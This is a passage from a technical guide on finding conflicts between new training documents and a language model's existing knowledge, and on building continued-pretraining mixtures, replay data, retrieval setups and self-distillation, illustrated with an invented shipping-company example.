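SLiCK does not separate new facts from contradictory ones. The model names neither Tomas Lind nor Ines Duarte, so SLiCK classifies both facts as Unknown. The model's wrong answers can be used to tell the two kinds of fact apart, as these invented results illustrate.

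| Fact in the documents | Greedy answers right (of 10) | Sampled answers right (of 160) | Most common wrong answer in the samples | SLiCK level | Sorted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norvik's home port is Bergen | 10 | 157 | Oslo, 2 times | HighlyKnown | Known |
| Norvik has 15 ships | 3 | 41 | 12, 102 times | MaybeKnown | Known, but with a strong rival |
| Tomas Lind runs Norvik | 0 | 0 | Anna Berg, 148 times | Unknown | Contradictory |
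| Ines Duarte runs Kestrel Tooling | 0 | 0 | David Miller, 5 times | Unknown | New |

The model gives one name for Norvik almost every time, while its answers about Kestrel vary widely. When asked the size of the fleet, the model sometimes gives the new figure, so the fact counts as known under SLiCK, but the model gives the old figure more often. A team that looked only at the SLiCK levels would miss this conflict.

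Xue and colleagues use a similar rule. They turn each training example into a multiple-choice question and flag a conflict if the model gives a wrong option a probability above a chosen threshold. This is quick, but a model with no information about Kestrel may still give a high probability to whichever name sounds most like a chief executive's. Open questions only reduce this problem, since models can also be too confident about people absent from their training data. Questions about invented companies again give the team a baseline. If the model names "David Miller" as the head of every invented firm, the same answer about Kestrel is a guess.

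### Why the document and the model disagree

Once the team has found a consistent disagreement, it needs to know the reason. The table extends the Norvik example with more invented facts.

| The document states | The model answers | Explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomas Lind is chief executive | Anna Berg | Update over time | The model also names Berg for 2025, and company filings confirm the change in 2026 |
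| Norvik has 900 employees | 1,400 | Difference of scope | The document counts only staff in Norway |
| Norvik was founded in 1897 | 1987 | Error in the document | The company register gives 1987 |
| Norvik's head office is in Oslo | Bergen | Error in the model | The register and older documents all give Oslo |

Each explanation requires a different correction. Adding a date to the change of chief executive and a place to the number of employees stops them from contradicting what the model learned. The team should correct the founding year before training. The head office is the only case where the model has to give up an answer that was never right. If a model released before March 2026 names Berg, the most likely explanation is an update.

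Differences of scope are easy to mistake for contradictions. One of Xue and colleagues' examples is the age below which children get special data protection, which is 16 under the EU's general rule and 14 in China. Some of their other examples are not contradictions. In one, a model is asked how to regularise a neural network (stop it from fitting its training data too closely). They count it as a conflict if the model lists an older technique and a newer one is preferred in the training data, though both answers can be right.

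### Detecting conflicts from inside the model

Clemente and colleagues tried to identify contradictory facts without asking the model any questions. They ran each statement through the model and recorded its activations, the values that its neurons produce. They also calculated gradients, which indicate how a training step on that statement would change the model, without taking the step. For each layer, they summarised the activations and gradients with simple statistics such as the mean, the spread and the quartiles. They then trained a small classifier on these statistics to label each statement as familiar, novel or conflicting.

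On a pretrained GPT-2 small, the classifier labelled 94.7 per cent of the statements correctly. With activations alone or gradients alone, it scored about 90 to 92 per cent. A version that used only the model's output probabilities scored 98.3 per cent. It combined the probabilities of the last few tokens with details of the other tokens to which the model gave high probability. The probabilities of the last few tokens alone, four numbers per statement, gave 85.2 per cent.

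These results come from roughly balanced data, with 1,000 novel statements, 1,000 conflicting ones and 600 familiar ones. The familiar group was smaller because GPT-2 could recall too few of the facts to fill it. All the statements were short and simple. GPT models generated the novel ones, and some were obviously fantastic, such as directions to the "Floating Academia of Zephyria" through the "Cloud Realms". The classifier may have learned to recognise odd names instead of new facts, and would then do worse on a plausible name like Kestrel Tooling. The conflicting group is also doubtful, because if its 1,000 statements altered 1,000 different facts, at least 400 of them contradicted facts that GPT-2 had not been shown to recall.

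Evidence from newer models is thinner and concerns a different kind of conflict, between the prompt and the model's memory. Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio (2025), in *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama 3 8B to detect whether a passage in the prompt contradicted what the model had memorised. The classifiers were about 80 per cent accurate on a test set in which half the cases contained a conflict, and did best around the 13th of the model's 32 layers. The same classifiers did little better than chance at detecting hallucinated answers. A team could place each new document in the prompt and run such classifiers, but nobody has shown that the results predict a conflict after training.

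Both methods also need labelled examples from the model that the team plans to train. The team would have to question the model to get these, so a classifier can extend the labels to more facts but cannot replace the questioning.

### Why most alarms are false

A detector that does well on balanced data can do badly when conflicts are rare. Suppose 200 of a team's 10,000 facts are contradictory. The team's detector flags 95 per cent of the contradictory facts (its sensitivity) and passes 95 per cent of the others (its specificity).

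| | Contradictory | Not contradictory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 190 | 490 | 680 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,310 | 9,320 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision, the share of flagged facts that are really contradictory, is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 200}{0.95 \times 200 + 0.05 \times 9{,}800} = \frac{190}{680} \approx 28\%$$

The detector finds nearly all the conflicts, but more than two-thirds of the facts it flags are not conflicts. If sensitivity and specificity were both 80 per cent, closer to the result for Llama 3, it would flag 2,120 facts, of which 160 would be real conflicts, a precision of under 8 per cent. Specificity matters most here, because raising it from 95 to 99 per cent, with sensitivity unchanged, lifts precision from 28 to 66 per cent.

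Precision also depends on how common conflicts are. Xue and colleagues estimated how often 35,000 fine-tuning examples conflicted with the public pretraining corpus of OLMo 2. They searched the corpus for related passages and had a GPT model compare each example with the closest matches. By this measure, 19.3 per cent of the examples were absent from the corpus and 14.5 per cent conflicted with it. If 14.5 per cent of a team's facts were contradictory, the first detector's precision would be 76 per cent. The estimate is rough, however. Another table in the paper gives conflict rates from 4.1 to 15.4 per cent for the data for six benchmarks.

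### What the second check should cover

A person or a stronger model should check the 680 flagged facts again. The reviewer should see the original sentence with its date and author, the questions the team asked, and a count of the model's answers. It is quickest to check first whether the extracted claim matches the sentence, since misread sentences and ambiguous questions will cause many of the false alarms. If it matches, the reviewer should ask whether the claim and the model's answer could both be true at different times or places, and only then decide which one is right.

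A stronger model can do the first two checks using the documents alone. For the third it needs outside evidence, such as a company register, because it may have been trained on the same outdated web pages. At two minutes per fact, a person could review all 680 in about 23 hours.

If time is short, the team should start with the facts that would do most harm if the model got them wrong, such as a drug dose or a legal deadline. It should then move to facts for which the model strongly favors a single different answer, and facts that many documents repeat, because an error in one of those would affect much of the training data. Even a dozen contradictions may be worth checking individually, since small numbers of them badly damaged unrelated knowledge in older models.

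Reviewing the flagged facts does not show how many conflicts the detector missed. In this example, 300 random facts from the unflagged group would contain only 0.3 conflicts on average, so finding none would mean little. A better test is to take 100 facts that the model knows well, change the answers, and count how many the detector flags. The team must then keep the altered facts out of the training data.

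### Facts the model fails to learn

A trial training run can reveal problems that the earlier checks missed. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned models until the loss stopped falling and then tested them on their own training examples, rewritten as multiple-choice questions. They counted an example as unlearned if the model never chose the right option in five attempts. On average, 15.3 per cent of the examples in ten datasets remained unlearned. The true figure may be higher, because the test misses most examples on which the model is guessing. A model guessing among four options would fail all five attempts only 24 per cent of the time.

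They then assigned the unlearned examples to five causes.

| Cause | Main sign | Share (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks background knowledge | It could not answer before training | 18.7 |
| The example conflicts with pretraining | It confidently gave another answer before training | 13.2 |
| The training examples contradict one another | Similar questions have incompatible answers | 14.1 |
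| Later training overwrote the example | Accuracy on early data falls as training continues | 17.4 |
| The model trained for too short a time | Accuracy is still rising when training ends | 14.6 |

The shares add up to 78 per cent, which leaves more than a fifth of the cases without a stated cause.

To test the first explanation, Xue and colleagues compared longer fine-tuning to continued pretraining on background documents about the missing subjects. On a set of medical questions, fine-tuning for 10 epochs instead of 2 raised the share of learned examples from 65.3 to only 66.8 per cent, while continued pretraining followed by fine-tuning raised it to 82.1 per cent. But continued pretraining also helped when they used it for conflicts with pretraining, so we can't tell from its success which of the two causes was responsible. Similar training also lowered OLMo 2's scores on six general benchmarks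 by 1.2 to 8.1 per cent.

If the model fails to learn that Lind runs Norvik, it is still useful to diagnose the failure in order. The team can first look for another document that names Berg, then check whether the original model consistently gave Berg's name, and only then train for longer.

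## Preparing the training mixture without the original data

Once a team has sorted its facts, it has to decide which documents to keep, how to word them, what older text to mix in, and in what order to train on it all. Researchers have tested some of these choices, mostly on small models.

### What to leave out

Deleting every fact the model does not know would remove what the training is meant to teach, though it would be the simplest safeguard against the damage new facts can do to old ones. A model trained only on what it could already state about Norvik Freight would never learn about Tomas Lind or Kestrel Tooling. Deletion would also bring little benefit in a short run, since Gekhman and colleagues found that unknown facts did almost no harm in the first few epochs.

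A team loses less by cutting other material:

- Errors, such as the founding year of 1897 that the company register contradicts.
- Near-copies. If 300 documents repeat the same paragraph about Norvik's safety policy, the model trains on it 300 times. A few versions are enough.
- Facts that expire quickly, such as a ship's position or this week's fuel price. The team can supply these in the prompt when someone asks.
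- Contradictions that nobody can resolve. For example, two documents may give different prices for a contract when no one knows which is right.

The team should keep many facts the model has already learned in the mixture, especially facts of the same kind as the new ones. In Dang and colleagues' experiments, new facts did the most damage when such examples were missing. If the documents name the chief executives of 50 unfamiliar suppliers, the mixture should also include chief executives the model has already learned.

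### Dates, changes and sources

The team can rewrite most contradictory claims so that the old answer and the new one are both true.

| Why the document and the model disagree | Sentence for the training text |
|---|---|
| The fact changed | Anna Berg ran Norvik Freight until March 2026, when Tomas Lind replaced her. |
| The figures count different things | Norvik has 900 employees in Norway and 1,400 worldwide. |
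| The model is wrong | Norvik's home port is Bergen, but its head office is in Oslo, according to the company register. |

Even in the last case, where the old answer was wrong, the sentence still connects Bergen with Norvik in a way that is correct.

The one-layer model that Wang and colleagues analysed suggests how a date could help. In that model, each token in the question adds to the score of each possible answer. Suppose that after training on dated text, the name Norvik supports Berg and Lind equally, while the token "2026" adds 3 more to Lind's score than to Berg's. If they are the only candidates, the probability of Lind for a question about 2026 is

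$$\Pr(\text{Lind}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-3}} \approx 0.95$$

Without a date in the question, the scores are equal and the probability is 0.5. In practice a year may have less influence than this, because years occur in text about almost everything. Wang and colleagues found that one-layer models paid less attention to tokens that occurred with many different answers, with a correlation stronger than −0.8.

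Most people who ask who runs Norvik will not give a date, and the model may answer as if it were an earlier year. In a verb-tense test by Van Adrichem and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B behaved as if the year were 2022. If a model answers for 2022, "Anna Berg" is consistent with all the dated training text. The team can put today's date in the prompt. It can also write most of the new documents in the present tense, naming only Lind, and describe the handover in a minority, because every sentence that names Berg also makes her name more probable.

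A label such as "Norvik internal memo, 12 March 2026" gives the model a source and a date to associate with a claim. Slocum and colleagues used short tags, along with ordinary web pages, to keep implanted facts out of unrelated answers. However, the model could learn to give Lind's name only when it sees the label. Varying the label's wording and leaving it off some documents should reduce that risk.

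This advice rests more on reasoning than on direct tests. None of the experiments described so far trains a model on the same contradictions with and without dates. A team could test this with 50 of its own contradictions by training one copy of the model on undated sentences, another on dated ones, and a third on dated sentences plus statements of what changed. It would then ask each copy who held the post in 2025, who holds it in 2026, and, without giving a date, who holds it.

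### Turning one document into many

A company may state a fact only once, and models learn poorly from a single statement. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, developed a method called EntiGraph that turns a small collection of documents into a large and varied one. It has two steps:

1. A language model reads a document and lists its main entities, such as people, places and concepts.
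2. The same model receives the document again with two or three of those entities, and writes an analysis of how they are related in that document. It does this for every pair and for some of the groups of three.

If the Norvik memo mentions Norvik Freight, Tomas Lind, Anna Berg, Bergen and the company's board, its five entities form 10 pairs and 10 groups of three, enough for 20 new texts. A longer document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three.

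Yang and colleagues tried the method on 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. They used GPT-4 Turbo to expand these to 455 million tokens, about 350 times as many, and trained Llama 3 8B on the result for two epochs. They then tested it on 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions about the texts.

| Model | Accuracy from memory (per cent) | Accuracy with retrieved passages in the prompt (per cent) |
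|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B before training | 39.49 | 60.35 |
| After training on EntiGraph text | 56.22 | 62.60 |

Training on the original 1.3 million tokens made the model worse at these questions, even after the researchers tuned the number of epochs and the share of replay. They suggest that heavy training on the books may have harmed the model's general English, because the books are much less varied than Llama's own corpus, and that the books state each fact in too few ways. Repeated paraphrasing improved the model more slowly than EntiGraph did, and the researchers stopped paraphrasing at 38 million tokens.

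EntiGraph adds no information to the documents, so the gain needs an explanation. Yang and colleagues offer a simplified model in which the documents link some pairs of entities directly, such as A with B and B with C, and a language model memorises only the links it has seen. Each round of generation picks a pair at random, such as A and C, and writes out the connection if the documents imply one. After t rounds, the share of all pairs that the model knows is roughly

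$$\text{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\left(1 - \sum_k \mu_k (1 - a_k)^t\right)$$

Here p is the share of pairs that the documents link directly, C determines how many more the model can eventually gain, a_k is the chance that one round of generation adds a given pair, and μ_k is the share of pairs with that chance. If every pair had a chance of 1 in 1,000, the model would gain 63 per cent of the available links after 1,000 rounds and 95 per cent after 3,000, so gains slow down. Generating more text never adds a fact that the documents do not imply. The formula closely fits the measured accuracy, which rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

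Generated text can also introduce errors. Giving the generator the source document each time makes it less likely to invent facts but does not prevent it. Contradictory facts carry an extra risk because the generator may have learned the old answer from the web. When asked about Berg and Norvik, it could write "Berg, who heads the company" in a text that should describe her as the former head. The team should extract claims from the generated documents and compare them with the originals, at least for every fact on its list of contradictions.

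Generated questions and answers are an alternative. They raised accuracy sharply in Yang and colleagues' test, but 28 million tokens of them cost over $5,000 at 2024 prices because the generator had to process long articles to produce short questions. Neither format has solved the underlying problem, and *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) still describes learning from small specialised collections as highly data-inefficient.

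### Making new facts less surprising

Varied text helps the model learn a fact, but the fact may still leak into unrelated answers, as vermilion did. To counter this, Sun and colleagues add intermediate steps that lead up to the surprising word, a method they call stepping-stone augmentation.

Before training, a team can find the texts that need this treatment by running the model on each document and looking for key words whose probability is below about one in a thousand. In "Kestrel Tooling's chief executive is Ines Duarte", the name would fall far below that level. A longer version might first introduce Duarte with her earlier job and the part of the business she managed, then state that she became chief executive. Her name has already appeared by that point, so the model gives it a higher probability.

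The first mention of Duarte's name is still surprising, so the rewriting may only move the surprise to a sentence about her earlier job. Sun and colleagues tested colours, places, jobs and foods, which general knowledge can make predictable much more easily than a person's name. The added steps must also come from the documents, because an invented career for Duarte would teach the model more false facts than it prevents.

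Adding other new facts to the mixture probably does not reduce the leakage. When Sun and colleagues trained a model on two surprising texts with different themes together, each leaked as much as it did when the model trained on it alone.

### Replay from an open corpus

The most practical source of replay text for most teams is an open web corpus that probably resembles the hidden one. Yang and colleagues used RedPajama for Llama 3. Each training batch had a 10 per cent chance of containing RedPajama text instead of synthetic text.

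When Yang and colleagues tuned the replay rate for the original books, they chose the value that gave the best accuracy on questions about those books. Their main tests measured what the model learned, not which older facts it lost, so they did not show that 10 per cent is the best rate for protecting old knowledge.

A random sample of web text also misses most rare subjects. In the earlier example, 40 documents in Dolma's 3 trillion tokens mention Berg and Norvik together. A random sample of 200 million tokens would contain, on average,

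$$40 \times \frac{200 \text{ million}}{3 \text{ trillion}} \approx 0.003$$

of them. The sample would rehearse grammar, common facts and general skills, but not what the model knows about Norvik. To rehearse that, the team has to search the open corpus for Norvik and for similar companies, and add those pages deliberately.

Replay also works better when it covers more of the old facts. Wang and colleagues compared two replay sets of the same size, drawn from the biographies of their invented people. One had a single biography of every person, and the other had two biographies of half of them. The model forgot noticeably less with the first set. A team with room for 50,000 pages about shipping should therefore choose pages about many companies over many pages about a few.

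An open corpus lacks the text that the developer licensed privately, and it does not reproduce how the developer filtered and weighted its data. It may also contain outdated pages. Most of RedPajama's Wikipedia documents were old copies, so replaying them could strengthen answers that the team wants to replace. Before training, the team should search the replay text for pages about the subjects on its list of contradictions, and add dates to those pages or remove them.

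### Replay that the model generates

A team can also ask the original model to write its own replay text before training begins. One such method, LAMOL, prompts the model with special tokens and lets it generate freely. Wang and colleagues found that this produced many near-copies, and proposed a method called STOC, short for "Selecting Tokens via attentiOn Contribution", which works as follows:

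1. The original model reads a new training document, and the program averages the attention each token receives across all layers and heads.
2. The program picks a short snippet of the document with high attention, on the theory that such tokens carry the most specific knowledge.
3. The original model continues the snippet, and the continuation becomes replay text.
4. A filter removes near-duplicates.

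The researchers compared the two methods, along with snippets picked at random, on Pythia-160M using their invented people. The table gives the percentage of old answers that began with the right token after training on the new people. The figure was about 95 per cent before this training and fell to about 9 per cent without replay.

| Share of replay in the data (per cent) | Random snippets | LAMOL | STOC |
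|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 55.9 |
| 33 | 18.3 | 20.9 | 54.9 |
| 20 | 16.6 | 20.5 | 49.8 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 12.9 | 22.0 |

With STOC, replay at 20 per cent kept most of the benefit of replay at 50 per cent, but at 10 per cent the benefit dropped sharply. The model learned the new people about equally well at every share. These scores overstate the method's performance because they count only the first token. The share of old answers that were completely right fell from 81 per cent before training to 25 per cent with STOC at 20 per cent replay and to 7 per cent at 10 per cent replay.

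The gains were smaller with real facts. On three sets of facts from model-editing tests, STOC at 20 per cent replay kept accuracy on old knowledge between 1 and 11 points higher than training without replay. In a larger test, Wang and colleagues trained models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on a billion tokens of legal text and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. On the subjects other than law, the models scored 22 to 24 per cent without replay, no better than guessing among four options. They scored about 39 per cent with LAMOL and 40 to 42 with STOC. For general knowledge, using any replay mattered much more than how the model generated it. The paper gives no scores from before the training, so we cannot tell how much of their original ability the models kept.

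Replay text generated by a model can cover only what the model can still produce, and it includes the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly places Norvik's head office in Bergen, the replay text may repeat the error hundreds of times. Some of the output is also garbled. For example, one published STOC sample has a graphics programming command in the middle of a biography.

Another weakness of STOC is that its generated replay can contradict the new data, because it prompts the old model with snippets from the new documents. A snippet that ends with "Norvik Freight's chief executive is" will produce "Anna Berg", in the present tense and without a date. If such passages make up 20 per cent of the text about the post and the rest names Lind, the mixture formula gives Berg a probability of about 20 per cent. The team should check the generated replay against its list of contradictions before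 training on it.

### Replay from the developer

A model's developer has the original text, and at least one developer sells controlled access to some of it. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers a service called Nova Forge for customers who want to train Amazon's Nova models further. Customers can blend their own data with Amazon-curated data during continued pretraining, fine-tuning, or an intermediate stage that Amazon calls mid-training. They can also start from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved earlier in its development.

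AWS says the text blended in during continued pretraining is Nova training data, so it should be closer to the original distribution than anything an outsider could assemble. AWS also presents blending as a way to reduce forgetting, but on its product page it mainly cites customers' reports of success on their own tasks, such as generating code, and gives no measurements of what the models forgot. Because these are the seller's claims, a team should test whether its model has kept its old knowledge before relying on them.

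Even if the blend works as described, the customer can't use it to find out which facts the model learned. A curated selection may contain nothing about Norvik, or it may include a page that still names Berg. The option is also available only for Nova, so it doesn't help a team that has already chosen Llama or Qwen.

| Source of replay | What it can rehearse | What it cannot restore |
|---|---|---|
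| Open web corpus | General skills, common facts, and rare subjects if the team searches for them | Private or licensed text, and the developer's filtering and weighting |
| The model's own output | Knowledge the model can still produce, even if its source was private | Facts it cannot recall, and the correct version of its errors |
| The developer's blend | Text from the original sources, or close to them | Anything outside the selection, and a record of what the model saw |

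Recrawled web pages may provide some replay by accident, but internal memos provide none.

### What to train on first and last

*Reuse, Don't Retrain* (Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether new kinds of data should come early or late in continued training. The Nvidia researchers had the original data for their 15-billion-parameter model, which had already trained on 8 trillion tokens. They trained it on another 300 billion tokens under three plans. Two of the plans added a set of questions and answers, which made up 10 per cent of the blend whenever it was present. The scores are averages over four tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and coding.

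| Data for the 300 billion tokens | Average score (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Before continued pretraining | 48.9 |
| Original blend throughout | 51.5 |
| Blend with questions and answers throughout | 53.4 |
| Original blend for 250 billion, then the blend with questions and answers for 50 billion | 54.3 |

Parmar and colleagues conclude that training should start close to the old distribution and introduce new data later. Changing the order made a difference of only 0.9 points, though, and repetition could explain some of it. The question set contained 2.8 billion tokens. If it made up 10 per cent of the 300 billion training tokens, the model would have seen it about 11 times, compared with less than twice when it appeared only at the end.

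Another of their comparisons suggests that teams without the original data don't have to copy its proportions exactly. The comparison covered four blends that changed the weights of the old sources, kept only the best web pages or dropped web pages altogether. All four scored slightly higher than the original blend, at 51.7 to 52.9 per cent. However, these blends all drew on the original sources, and the tests did not measure whether the models had lost facts.

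Dang and colleagues tested a method they call KnownPatch, in which they fine-tuned a model on facts it did not know, then on a small set of facts it did know at the very end. The known facts made up 5, 10 or 20 per cent of all the data. For comparison, they trained another model on the same data in random order.

With 20 per cent of known facts at the end, accuracy on people the model had learned about earlier came close to that of a model fine-tuned only on known facts, and accuracy on ordinary Wikidata questions was slightly higher. Even 5 per cent gave substantially higher accuracy than the same data in random order. The benefit also extended to kinds of fact missing from the final set, so the model was not merely relearning the examples it had just seen. Dang and colleagues attribute the recovery to attention, because the model attended more to people's names after the final stage.

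These were fine-tuning runs on short questions, so a long run on documents may behave differently. A final stage of old facts could weaken some of the new ones, so the team should test old and new facts before and after that stage.

A team can follow both the advice to put new data late and the advice to put known facts last. In Parmar and colleagues' best plan, old data still made up 90 per cent of the final blend. The team can begin with mostly familiar text, train on most of its new facts in the middle alongside steady replay, and finish with a short stage of known facts.

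### A mixture for one billion tokens

Suppose the Norvik team plans to train an 8-billion-parameter open-weight model on 1 billion tokens. It has 2 million tokens of documents, which contain 10,000 facts. The team has sorted these facts into 5,000 new ones, 200 contradictory ones that it has checked and dated, and 4,800 that are already encoded in the model.

| Material | Tokens (millions) | Reason for the share |
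|---|---|---|
| Varied text about new facts | 600 | Gives each fact about 240 documents of 500 tokens |
| Dated text about contradictory facts | 50 | Gives each fact about 500 documents, because GPT-2 needed about twice as many epochs to learn contradictory facts as new ones |
| Broad sample of an open web corpus | 200 | In the STOC test, most of the protection remained at 20 per cent replay but not at 10 |
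| Open web pages about shipping and similar companies | 50 | A random sample would almost never mention them, and similar names are the most exposed to interference |
| Text from the original model, checked for errors and outdated claims | 50 | May rehearse knowledge from private sources, but repeats mistakes, so the share is small |
| Known facts, written in the same styles as the new ones | 50 | KnownPatch already helped at 5 per cent, and damage spreads most easily between similar wordings |

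The 650 million tokens of new and contradictory material are 325 times the size of the original documents, close to EntiGraph's expansion ratio. The other 350 million tokens, 35 per cent of the mixture, are replay text for retaining old knowledge. Yang and colleagues used only 10 per cent, but the team uses more because it cares about old facts as well as new ones and can't check how well its replay text matches the hidden corpus.

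The team could then arrange the material in three stages.

| Stage | New and contradictory text (millions of tokens) | Old material (millions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 50 | 100, all from the broad web sample |
| Main | 600 | 200, from the rest of the web sample, the shipping pages and the model's own text |
| Final | 0 | 50, all known facts |

Replay makes up two-thirds of the opening stage and a quarter of the main one. Within each stage, the team should shuffle the documents so that hundreds of texts about the same company do not appear in a row.

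These shares are a starting point, because the evidence comes from different models, some very small, and each test changed only one or two of the choices. The best mixture will also depend on the learning rate.

A trial with a tenth of the data would take less than five hours, compared with about 46 for the full run. These estimates assume the speed that Yang and colleagues reached with a model of this size, 6,090 tokens per second on eight H100 chips. The trial should keep the same proportions but cover a tenth of the facts, so that each fact still appears in as many documents as planned. If the model loses common facts and general skills, the team should add more of the broad web sample. If it loses facts about other shipping companies, adding pages about those companies is likely to help more.

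## Choosing how to update the weights, or using retrieval instead

A team can train the model on some of the facts in its documents and use retrieval for the rest. In retrieval, a search program finds documents relevant to a user's question and adds them to the prompt. For the facts it trains on, the team has to choose an update method, and these methods differ in how much old knowledge they preserve and how much new knowledge they add.

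### Training compared with retrieval

Mousavi and colleagues used their updated Wikipedia pages to compare each model's best checkpoint from continued pretraining (CPT) with the original model given retrieved text in its prompt. They searched either all 9,171 pages or only the correct page for that text. Each cell gives the score for common names, then for rare ones.

| Model | Before training | Best CPT checkpoint | Retrieval from all pages | Retrieval from the correct page |
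|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 49 / 33 | 56 / 42 | 56 / 47 | 64 / 61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60 / 44 | 63 / 47 | 63 / 55 | 67 / 70 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38 / 22 | 50 / 33 | 56 / 44 | 62 / 58 |

Retrieval from all pages did at least as well as training on common names, and beat it by 5 to 11 points on rare ones. The gap between the last two columns comes from search errors, so a better search program could add up to 15 points on rare names without any change to the model. Training did better on one measure, raising the number of people and places on which OLMo scored at least 60 per cent from 17 to 33, while retrieval from all pages raised it only to 25.

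The comparison favors training in that the researchers used the test questions to pick the best checkpoint, but it also puts training at a disadvantage because the model was trained on only one version of each page. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on varied synthetic text, it came within about 4 points of retrieval, and combining training with retrieval worked best.

Retrieval also makes corrections faster. *KARLA* (2026) describes a system that lets a model look up values in a knowledge base. One test replaced all the facts about each subject with those of another subject of the same type. Updating the knowledge base required no training, whereas fine-tuning needed hundreds of update steps to absorb the revised facts. Larger models adapted faster but still needed hundreds of steps.

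### Conflicts between the prompt and stored answers

The main risk of retrieval is that the model gives its stored answer even though the document contradicts it. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, developed a simple test for this. They took questions that a model answered correctly with a document in the prompt, replaced the answer throughout the document, and asked again. In one example, the altered document states that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answers "Germany". They summarised the results as a memorisation ratio,

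$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

where p_o is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer and p_s the share on which it gives the substitute.

T5 models fine-tuned on questions from web searches rarely gave the substitute answer in more than half of cases. They gave the original answer in up to 20 per cent of cases, and models fine-tuned on news questions did so in up to 75 per cent. Many of the remaining answers matched neither version, so a conflict can also produce a new error. The ratio of original to substitute answers rose with model size, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

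More recent evidence is more favourable to retrieval. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-Based Continual Learning*, collected 3,268 questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly. For each one they put a false answer in the prompt and a different false answer in an adapter, a small set of added weights. The model gave the prompt's answer 57.1 per cent of the time, the adapter's 27.2 per cent and its original answer 8.75 per cent. Before the test, the average probability it gave its original answer was 0.96 on the questions where it kept that answer and 0.84 on those where it followed the prompt.

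The researchers then swapped the two false statements, so that the prompt contained the other one. The model still followed the prompt on 71 per cent of the questions where it had done so before the swap. Where a statement appears seems to matter more than what it says. However, a second network generated these adapters directly from text, so adapters that a team trains itself may compete more strongly or weakly with the prompt.

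If thousands of old pages taught the model that Anna Berg runs Norvik Freight, it may keep giving her name even when a memo in the prompt names someone else. The team can reduce this risk by training the model to answer from the documents it is given. When Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned models on documents with substituted answers, reliance on memorised answers fell to a negligible level, and scores on questions from another source rose by 4 to 7 per cent. A model trained this way will also repeat errors in documents more readily, so the team has to keep its document collection accurate.

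### Which facts suit each route

Training a model on a fact that soon changes creates another knowledge conflict, because a later document then has to override the answer the model learned. This is a strong argument for retrieving short-lived facts instead of training on them. The other recommendations below combine the evidence above with practical reasoning.

| Material | Route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
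| Prices, ship positions, current staff lists | Retrieval | The team can replace a document immediately |
| Rare names with one clear source, such as Ines Duarte | Retrieval | Its advantage over training was largest for rare names |
| Contract terms, doses and legal deadlines | Retrieval | A reader can check the answer against the source |
| House style, technical vocabulary and document formats | Training | They affect most answers, and no single document supplies them |
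| Stable background about the industry | Training, with retrieval for details | It helps with questions for which a search may miss the right page |
| An important change, such as Tomas Lind's appointment | Retrieval, and training if the old name keeps appearing | The old answer may also appear when the search finds nothing |

Zheng and colleagues found that models could not reliably link facts when one was in the original weights, another in the adapter and a third in the prompt. A system asked where the chief executive of Norvik's largest supplier works should therefore retrieve both the supplier's name and the location of its chief executive's office, even if the model has already learned one of them.

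### Self-distillation

For facts that go into the weights, the best protection in a direct comparison came from self-distillation, which penalises a model for departing from the output probabilities of an earlier, frozen copy of itself. Kaplan and colleagues call the frozen copy the teacher and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{\tau^2}{|M|}\sum_{j \in M} \text{KL}\left(q_j^{(\tau)} \,\|\, p_j^{(\tau)}\right)$$

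averaged over the training examples. The first term is the usual next-token loss. In the second, M is the set of token positions in an example, q_j holds the teacher's probabilities at position j and p_j those of the model in training, both at temperature τ. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two sets of probabilities differ:

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_o q(o)\,\log\frac{q(o)}{p(o)}$$

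*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) calls this direction forward KL. It weights each difference by the teacher's probability, while reverse KL uses the probability from the model being trained. Forward KL therefore grows most when the model being trained gives a low probability to an answer that has a high probability under the teacher.

It may seem odd that a model can learn anything new under such a penalty. A simplified calculation shows how. At a single position, with τ = 1 and a as the answer in the training text, the probabilities that minimise the loss are

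$$p(o) = \frac{\mathbf{1}[o = a] + \lambda\, q(o)}{1 + \lambda}$$

With λ = 1, the new answer gets at least half the probability, and the other answers keep their old proportions within the remainder. If the teacher gave "David Miller" 3 per cent as the head of Kestrel Tooling and Ines Duarte almost nothing, the best compromise gives Duarte about 50 per cent and Miller 1.5 per cent. Ordinary training would push Duarte towards 100 per cent. A model that outputs its most probable answer gives "Duarte" after either kind of training, but one that samples would often give another name after self-distillation.

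Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on facts it already knew, so that it learned the question format. They froze that version as the teacher, then trained the model on the full mixture of known and new facts with λ = 1 and τ = 0.5. Accuracy on separate known facts ended about 2 points below its peak, compared with 15 points for standard fine-tuning. The model still learned 93.4 per cent of the new facts, compared with 94.6 per cent without the penalty.

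The results held for Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. With self-distillation, their final accuracy on known facts was about 95 per cent, compared with 85 to 86 per cent after standard fine-tuning. The gain was larger on facts the models knew less firmly, where accuracy was 62 to 65 per cent with self-distillation and 45 to 49 per cent without it.

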